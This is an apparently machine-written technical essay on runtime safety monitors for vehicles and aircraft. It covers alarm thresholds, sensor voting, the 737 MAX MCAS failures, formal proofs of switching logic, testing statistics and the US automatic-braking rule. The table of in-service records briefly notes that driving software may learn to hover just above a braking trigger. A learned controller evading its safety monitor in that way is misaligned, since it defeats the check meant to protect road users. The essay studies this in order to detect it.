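Some designers make monitors err toward false activation rather than missed activation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) calls a monitor *cautious* if its risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with access to the same observations. With the same alarm threshold, a cautious monitor activates whenever the ideal one would, and sometimes when it would not. But even the ideal monitor can be wrong if the observations omit something important, so this kind of caution does not protect against monitoring the wrong variable.

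### Waiting for more readings

The vehicle could be set to brake only after three consecutive readings below the threshold. If false readings were independent, three in a row would occur once in $10^{18}$ readings, and the 360 false activations would disappear.

False readings are not independent, because a steel plate in the road reflects radar in one reading after another. If 1% of false readings last long enough to pass the test, the vehicle still brakes unnecessarily 3.6 times in 10,000 hours. That is a hundredfold improvement, but still far worse than the one in $10^{18}$ that independence would imply.

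At 0.1 seconds per reading, waiting for the second and third readings adds 0.2 seconds to the delay, which raises the threshold in the delay budget from 14.8 m to 17.9 m at 10 m/s. If the designer adds the wait but leaves the threshold at 15 m, the vehicle can hit the obstacle at up to 5.3 m/s. The wait is even longer when the sensor misses a real obstacle in one of the readings, because every missed reading restarts the count. If the sensor misses 2% of readings at random, about 6% of genuine activations take more than three readings.

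The delay is hard to avoid by processing the readings more cleverly. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a result from *quickest detection*, the statistical problem of noticing a change in noisy data as soon as possible. The expected delay grows in proportion to $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate, divided by the information each reading carries about the change. Reducing $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore doubles the delay, and reducing it to one in a billion triples the delay. A better sensor shortens the delay at any given false-alarm rate.

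*QFabric* (Bhattacharya and Chakraborty, 2026) measured what happens without the wait. The test concerns timing on a small computer board, not physical safety, but the rule has the same structure. The board has a main processor running Linux and a separate microcontroller. A monitor checks whether tasks finish on time over windows of 20 runs, and can respond by moving a task to the microcontroller. A window counts as bad if more than 1% of its runs are late, so a single late run is enough.

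QFabric normally acts after three bad windows in a row. Bhattacharya and Chakraborty replayed measured timings for a chain of four tasks in 30 combinations of workload, background load and software priority. QFabric moved nothing in any of them, which was correct, because the microcontroller was slower in every case. They then repeated the test with a version that acted on a single bad window.

| | Three bad windows | One bad window |
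|---|---|---|
| Combinations in which the monitor moved a task | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moves that helped | none needed | 0 |
| Moves later reversed | none needed | 5 |

All seven moves were responses to brief stalls that would have passed without action. In one case, the time within which 95% of runs finished rose from 0.58 to 103 milliseconds, and the share of late runs rose from 0.2% to 6.4%. A further safeguard, *probation*, checks the six windows after a move and undoes the move if too many runs are late. It reversed five of the moves, and the other two were still on probation when the recordings ended.

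This is good evidence that acting on one bad window can do harm, but it doesn't show that three is the right number, because moving a task never helped on this board. A test of missed activation would need cases where the response is useful and waiting for three windows delays or prevents it. Probation also works only if the system can undo the response. A vehicle can release its brakes if the obstacle turns out to be a steel plate, but by then another vehicle may have hit it from behind.

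Spotorno and colleagues propose a monitor that tracks how long a mismatch between prediction and measurement persists, how large it is, and how uncertain the system is about which of its models applies. Sensor faults, outside disturbances and modelling errors can all produce the same mismatch, so a single spike is not enough to identify the cause. Spotorno and colleagues present the monitor as a design to be tested and have not yet shown how many errors it avoids.

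### Voting among sensors

Extra sensors can reduce errors without delaying activation. In the table, each sensor is assumed to miss 1% of real obstacles and give one false reading in a million, with all errors independent.

| Arrangement | Real obstacles missed | False activations in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 360 |
| Two sensors, either can activate | 0.01% | 720 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2% | 0.0004 |
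| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.001 |

Using two sensors reduces either missed or false activations but doubles the other. Using three sensors and activating the constraint when at least two detect a crossing reduces both, so process plants and aircraft commonly use this arrangement. Technicians can also take one sensor out for testing while the other two remain in service.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose 5% of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as heavy rain or a bug in shared software. The voting system then misses about 0.08% of obstacles instead of 0.03%, and false activations rise from 0.001 to 18. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same type would barely change these figures. Spotorno and colleagues list sensors, preprocessing, hardware, data and software tools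 as places to look for such common causes.

Combining different kinds of sensor helps, because radar still works in glare that blinds a camera, and a camera can show that a steel plate is flat when it registers as an obstacle on radar. But different kinds of sensor also disagree more often when nothing is wrong, so the designer has to decide how the vehicle should respond to a disagreement.

### When the signal disappears

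A missing reading is easier to handle than a wrong one, because the monitor can detect its absence. Process plants often wire a shutdown valve so that it needs power to stay open and closes if a cable breaks or the power fails. The vehicle could similarly brake whenever the radar signal stops. SEVI's uncertainty trigger extends the idea to a learned critic that has too little data.

The default turns every brief loss of signal into a false activation. If the vehicle loses 5% of its readings at random and brakes each time, it brakes 1,800 times an hour. If it waits for three missing readings in a row, it brakes about four times an hour, and if it waits for six, about once in 1,900 hours. Waiting for the sixth missing reading instead of braking at the first adds half a second to the delay budget. At this rate of loss, replacing the radio link or the cable would be a better use of money than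 tuning the default.

The monitor also has to detect a signal that has stopped changing. A reading stuck at 40 m looks normal on its own, so the monitor should compare it with the vehicle's motion. At 10 m/s, the gap to a stationary object shrinks by 1 m between readings. If the reading stays at 40 m for a second, either the object is moving away at the same speed as the vehicle or the sensor has failed.

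Defaulting to the response makes sense only if the response is safer than doing nothing, which is usually true of braking on an empty road but isn't true of a function that pushes an aircraft's nose down.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. It operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

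On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and the investigators could not confirm that the airline's engineers had tested it properly after installing it the day before. MCAS relied on that sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

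MCAS activated repeatedly because of its release condition. It stopped when a pilot used the electric trim switches to raise the nose, but it could activate again five seconds after the pilot released them if the angle still appeared too high. The sensor was faulty and the aircraft's actual angle was not too high, so the trigger condition stayed true whatever the pilots did. On the previous flight, another crew had the same fault and survived by switching off the electric motor that MCAS used.

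On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated on a false reading again, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5° while the right one read about 15°. No airliner climbs at an angle of attack as high as 74.5°, so a simple plausibility check would have rejected the reading. That check would have missed the 21° error on the Lion Air flight, which MCAS could have caught only by comparing the two sensors.

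When two sensors disagree, their readings alone aren't enough to tell which is right. Boeing's revised software, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, therefore switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5°. This risks a missed activation to avoid a false one, which is the right choice for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The new software also activates only once for each high angle of attack, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

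Boeing had assumed in its original safety assessment that pilots would correct a false activation. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering MCAS without simulating the sensor fault that would cause it. A real sensor fault also set off a stall warning and several alerts about unreliable instruments, so the pilots had to diagnose the problem under much worse conditions than in the test.

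### Putting numbers on an imperfect monitor

Many safety proofs for runtime assurance assume a monitor that never misses. A designer can instead measure the monitor's miss rate, false-alarm rate and detection delay and use these to bound the risk of the whole system, though the bound can be no more reliable than the measurements.

A simple version for the vehicle shows how the quantities combine. Let $r$ be the number of real emergencies per hour, $m$ the share that the monitor misses, and $q$ the share that it detects too late for the brakes to prevent a collision. Let $f$ be the number of false activations per hour and $k$ the probability that one of them causes a collision. If the brakes always work, the expected number of collisions per hour is at most

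$$r(m + q) + fk.$$

It is an upper limit because some obstacles the monitor misses will move out of the way. The detection delay affects the limit through $q$, which depends on how often the delay exceeds the time the threshold allows.

Suppose a system has one emergency and 360 false activations in 10,000 hours. It misses 1% of emergencies and detects 0.5% late, and each needless stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a collision. The first term of the bound, for missed and late activations, is $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The second, for false activations, is $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$, more than twice as large. Now suppose that requiring three consecutive readings cuts false activations to 3.6 in 10,000 hours, and the designer moves the threshold out to keep $q$ the same. Even if the miss rate doubles to 2%, the total falls by half, from $5.1 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

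A monitor's measured error rates can change once it is in use outside the laboratory. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. One monitor, with its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation data, had a rate of 26.5% in use. It was still good at ranking runs by how likely they were to fail, so the problem was its threshold. A low false-alarm rate also does not guarantee that acting on a monitor's alarms will help. Another monitor had a rate of only 2.3%, but intervening on its alarms was estimated to make outcomes worse.

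*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes a term for changed conditions in its bound on the miss rate:

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \text{TV}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the miss rate the designer will accept, and $n$ is the number of recorded faults used to set the alarm threshold. TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how much the faults in use differ from the recorded ones, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With $\delta$ at 5% and 99 recorded faults, the bound is 6% if conditions stay the same and 16% if TV is 0.1. More recordings shrink only the middle term. The designer rarely knows TV, so the formula is more useful for showing that changed conditions can raise the miss rate than for calculating that rate on a new road.

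Acting on an alarm tests its usefulness more directly. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated scenarios in which its monitor had raised an alarm before a collision, this time with full braking from the moment of the alarm. Braking prevented the collision in 82 of them. Without any change to its thresholds, the monitor also met its preset criterion with readings up to 100 milliseconds late, with noise, and with a 5% chance of losing each reading. The braking experiment did not include the same braking at moments without an alarm, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the alarm's timing rather than from braking at all.

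## Testing the rule before and after deployment

A reviewer needs more evidence than simulated braking tests before approving a rule. Engineers usually begin by proving that the switching logic is correct. They then search for failures in simulation, test the whole chain from sensor to brakes on the real machine, and keep monitoring it in service. This order saves money because a flaw in the logic is easy to correct on paper but may require a recall once vehicles are on the road. Each later stage also checks assumptions made in the earlier ones.

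### What a proof of the switching logic covers

The computer-checked proof for drones extends a general proof for Simplex architectures by the same NASA researchers. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues built the general proof in PVS, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. To apply it to a particular machine, an engineer chooses a handover condition and proves that it is true whenever the monitor's check fails. The engineer also proves that the backup controller keeps the system safe from every state that meets this condition. The system must also start safe and stay safe between checks. The framework then supplies the proof for the whole system. The primary controller can be a neural network, because the proof uses only a bound on what that controller can do.

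The paper's example is a vehicle that accelerates from rest towards a wall and must stay a minimum distance from it. Suppose the wall is 25 m from the start, the minimum distance is 5 m, and the vehicle can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². The vehicle then has 20 m in which to move. The handover condition is that it is in the first half of the 20 m and travelling at no more than 10 m/s. Braking from 10 m/s takes 10 m, so the vehicle can stop within the 20 m.

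The monitor checks only at intervals, so it has to switch before the halfway point. At full acceleration, the vehicle is moving at 9.5 m/s when it is 9 m from the start, and 0.1 seconds later it reaches the halfway point, 10 m, at 10 m/s. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must switch at about 9 m. Slagel and colleagues report that working through the proof also led them to a limit on the time between checks. Here the limit is 2 seconds, the time the vehicle takes to reach the halfway point from rest. They found similar limits in their later work on drones.

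A proof covers only the property it states. As published, the example's braking law does not end at a standstill, so the model vehicle stops and then reverses away from the wall at increasing speed. The theorem still holds because it concerns only the wall ahead. Similarly, one of the rules in the drone work proves only that some course of events lets the primary controller regain control, so a drone could satisfy the rule and still remain under its backup controller for a whole flight.

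### Proofs for the states a system visits

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, object that many designs of this kind assume a verified backup controller and correct switching logic. BC-Simplex is one of the exceptions. Verification is hard because the overestimates in reachability analysis accumulate. The proven recoverable set is then too small, so the backup takes over unnecessarily.

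Their solution is to prove a modest set of states recoverable before deployment and extend the set during operation. Suppose the first proof covers speeds up to 8 m/s. When the driving software is about to take the vehicle to 8.5 m/s, the monitor hands control to the backup and then analyses what the backup would do from the state the vehicle has just avoided. If the analysis proves that state safe, the monitor adds it to the recoverable set, along with every state the backup could reach from it, and does not intervene there again. If the proof fails, the program looks for a patch, a short sequence of commands to bring the vehicle back into the proven set. The system needs fewer new proofs as the driving software returns to states it has visited before. The method also handles rules with deadlines, but it requires linear equations of motion.

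The drawback for a reviewer is that the recoverable set in use is no longer the approved one. Each addition has a proof, but all the proofs rely on the same model. If the model overstates the braking rate by 10%, every addition may include states that are not recoverable. The developer should therefore log each addition so that investigators can reconstruct which set was in force on a given day.

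### What the proofs leave to be tested

The proof in the NASA example assumes that the brakes respond as soon as a check fails. If the vehicle keeps accelerating for another 0.2 seconds before they respond, it stops 0.8 m from the wall instead of 5 m. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't account for this delay. The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues had the same problem and strayed much further from its path than its proof allowed.

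| Assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² | Measure stops with a full load, worn tyres and hot brakes on the worst surface permitted |
| The gap and speed readings are accurate | Compare them with reference instruments, including in rain and glare |
| The monitor checks every 0.1 s | Record the longest interval on the production computer with every other program running |
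| The driving software cannot exceed its acceleration limit | Command full acceleration at each speed, including downhill |
| The program matches the logic in the proof | Feed the same inputs to both and compare the outputs |
| The obstacle does not move towards the vehicle | Simulate approaching traffic and measure the gap left |

### Searching for failures in simulation

Random simulation is slow to find rare combinations of events. Suppose the vehicle is speeding up at 2 m/s² in 5% of approaches, the gap crosses the threshold just after a reading in 10%, and the next two readings are lost in 0.04%. All three happen together about once in 500,000 approaches. When they do, and the sensor also reads 0.5 m too long, a vehicle with the 14.8 m threshold hits the obstacle at up to 5.5 m/s.

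Search-based testing looks for such cases deliberately. A program chooses the inputs, runs the simulation, and scores the result by the gap left when the vehicle stops. It then changes the inputs and keeps the changes that reduce the gap. Each of the three events above reduces the gap, so the program can find them one at a time instead of waiting for all three to occur together by chance.

Compliance with the rule would be a poor measure of safety, because a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² when a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead can obey the 15 m rule and still hit her.

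The search should cover at least three kinds of input. Some should make the gap cross the threshold quickly. For example, if a cyclist rides towards the vehicle at 3 m/s, the gap can shrink by 21.6 m between crossing the threshold and the vehicle stopping, so a threshold of 14.8 m is far too short. Other inputs should keep the gap close to the threshold, as when the vehicle follows a lorry. For these, the number of activations per minute is a better score because it reveals a bad release condition. The rest should combine a threshold crossing with a sensor fault, such as freezing, drift or lost readings, at the worst moment.

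A search for failures doesn't show how often they would happen in real use. The program deliberately picks bad cases, so ten failures in 1,000 runs do not mean that 1% of real approaches would fail. Finding no failures doesn't show that there are none, since a better search might have found some.

### Testing the whole chain

Hardware tests use a real object, the production sensor and computer, and the actual brakes. They mainly serve to measure the end-to-end delay, because testing each component separately can miss delays between components. The vehicle's total delay must not exceed 0.3 seconds.

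Engineers should also create faults during an approach, for instance by unplugging the radar or overloading the computer. The test has to reproduce the fault itself, whereas Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS reproduced only the activation a fault would cause. Repeated proof tests can later show whether the hardware still works, but they do not replace this first test of the complete function.

### How many activations a claim needs

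Suppose the monitor misses a share $m$ of real emergencies. The probability that it handles $n$ independent emergencies without a miss is $(1-m)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $m$, the tester needs enough emergencies to make a perfect record unlikely at that rate:

$$(1-m)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{m}.$$

A record of 300 emergencies without a miss supports the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, and a record of 3,000 supports a rate below about 0.1%. If a miss occurs, the same claim can still be supported, but it requires more emergencies.

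| Misses observed | Emergencies needed to support 1% | Emergencies needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance. Otherwise, a developer could keep testing after each miss until the results happened to look good.

Many hours of operation can provide little evidence about how often the monitor misses real emergencies. If the vehicle meets one emergency in 10,000 hours, it will meet about ten in 100,000 hours. If it handles all ten correctly, the tester can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 26%. The remaining hours add almost nothing to this estimate, because the monitor had nothing to detect. They do help establish the rate of *false* activations. If there are none in 100,000 hours, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per 100,000 hours.

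At that frequency, collecting 300 real emergencies would take 3 million hours, or a year of service for 1,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from staged emergencies, which are rarely independent. Suppose a tester runs ten approaches in each of 30 situations, and the vehicle either always succeeds or always fails in a given situation. The 300 runs then provide only as much evidence as 30 independent runs, and a perfect record supports only the conclusion that the miss rate is below 9.5%. Testers learn much more from trying new situations than from repeating the same ones, and the mix should resemble what the vehicle will meet in use.

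A change to the detection software also restarts the count, unless the developer can show that the change does not affect detection. The proof of the switching logic may still hold.

### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which applies to new cars and light trucks, is the most detailed public acceptance test for a rule like the vehicle's. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires automatic braking for vehicles ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h. The track tests cover a narrower range.

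| Situation | Speed of the tested car | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 with some braking by the driver | Daylight |
| Car ahead travelling at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 with some braking by the driver | Daylight |
| Car ahead brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | Daylight, starting 12–40 m behind |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Daylight, with one version also in the dark |
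| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and dark |

A robot presses the brake pedal in place of the driver about one second after the collision warning, hard enough to produce 0.4 g of deceleration. The automatic system has to supply any further braking needed.

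The car passes a run only if it does not touch the dummy or the target vehicle. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. The agency rejected the request in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), estimating that granting it would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious ones and one more death each year in the pedestrian case alone.

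Carmakers also wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, say, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused this too. The older braking standard allows repeated runs because human test drivers may need several attempts to get the best out of the brakes, but these tests involve no human braking. A car that fails 20% of runs would have an 85% chance of passing under the five-out-of-seven rule, but only a 21% chance if it had to succeed in all seven. Even so, a clean result is weak evidence of a low miss rate, since a car that fails 5% of runs still has a 60% chance of passing ten in a row.

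In NHTSA's tests of automatic emergency braking, a car passes if it avoids hitting the target, and the manufacturer chooses the threshold for braking. NHTSA amended the wording in 2024 to make clear that it does not evaluate when the brakes come on. This allows different designs, but a car that stops 1 cm from the target passes just like one that stops 3 m away. The tests are also run on a dry, high-grip track with clean sensors. A car travelling at 80 km/h that brakes at 9 m/s² can start braking 27.4 m from the target and pass. If a wet road limited it to 5 m/s², the same threshold would lead to a collision at 53 km/h.

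Two tests at 80 km/h check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The car fails either test if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from any manual braking, so brief, gentle automatic braking is acceptable.

NHTSA concedes that these two tests are not comprehensive and relies on defect investigations and recalls to address the problems they miss. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, argued that more sensitive systems would brake falsely more often and cause rear-end collisions. The agency replied that the group had no data to show this. But the agency had no such data either, and it assumed in its analysis that the rate of false braking would stay the same as in existing cars. A moderate increase in that rate would probably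 not make the rule's costs exceed its benefits, which the agency put at 17 to 21 times the costs. But the tests could not detect such an increase, because a system can pass both and still brake falsely every few hundred hours.

The standard also requires the car to monitor itself for faults, including blocked sensors, and to warn the driver if it can no longer meet the requirements. The manufacturer must not provide an off switch, with a few exceptions such as towing and police vehicles.

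The rule is not yet in force for new cars, and its date may change. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the change is not final. The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

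NHTSA says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier the agency was more optimistic, pointing out that the share of cars that avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56% in a single model year, in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the proposed delay unnecessary. The proposal would also add a procedure for testing whether a car detects its own faults, which the agency refused to add in 2024. It also asks for data on false braking.

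### Records to keep in service

A test shows how the vehicle performed when it was new, on the days of the test. Later, the brakes wear, engineers update the software, and the operator may send the vehicle to busier streets. Each time the constraint activates, the vehicle should therefore store the sensor readings and commands from several seconds before to several seconds after, along with the software version and the threshold in force.

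| Record | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Margin left at each activation | Shrinking gaps at standstill suggest worn brakes, slippery roads or a threshold set too close |
| Time from crossing to response | Any delay above 0.3 s breaks an assumption behind the threshold |
| Time spent near the threshold | A cluster of gaps just above 15 m suggests that the driving software has learned to avoid the trigger |
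| False activations per hour | A rise suggests a failing sensor or surroundings that differ from those in the tests |
| Overrides by people | Drivers who accelerate through the braking, or switch it off, have stopped trusting it |

The margin is the most useful of these because it can reveal a problem before a collision happens. If the braking rate falls from 5 to 4.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 1.1 m more to stop from 10 m/s. A fleet operator would see the gaps at standstill shrink by that amount, while the number of collisions might stay at zero for years. The operator has to compare activations at similar speeds.

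Missed activations leave no direct record, so the operator has to look for other evidence. A collision may indicate one, as may a driver braking hard when the constraint did not activate. The operator can also run a slower, more accurate detection program over stored sensor data and list the obstacles that the vehicle's monitor missed. Both programs may miss the same obstacles, so this method may not find every missed activation.

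The operator should decide in advance which results will prompt action. If the design predicts 3.6 false activations in 10,000 hours, five or six are unremarkable. Ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 250 such periods, so they justify an investigation. A single delay above 0.3 seconds also justifies an investigation, even if the vehicle stopped safely, because the threshold was calculated assuming a maximum delay of 0.3 seconds. Until the operator finds the cause, it can lower the vehicle's top speed, which restores some of the lost margin without changing the rule.
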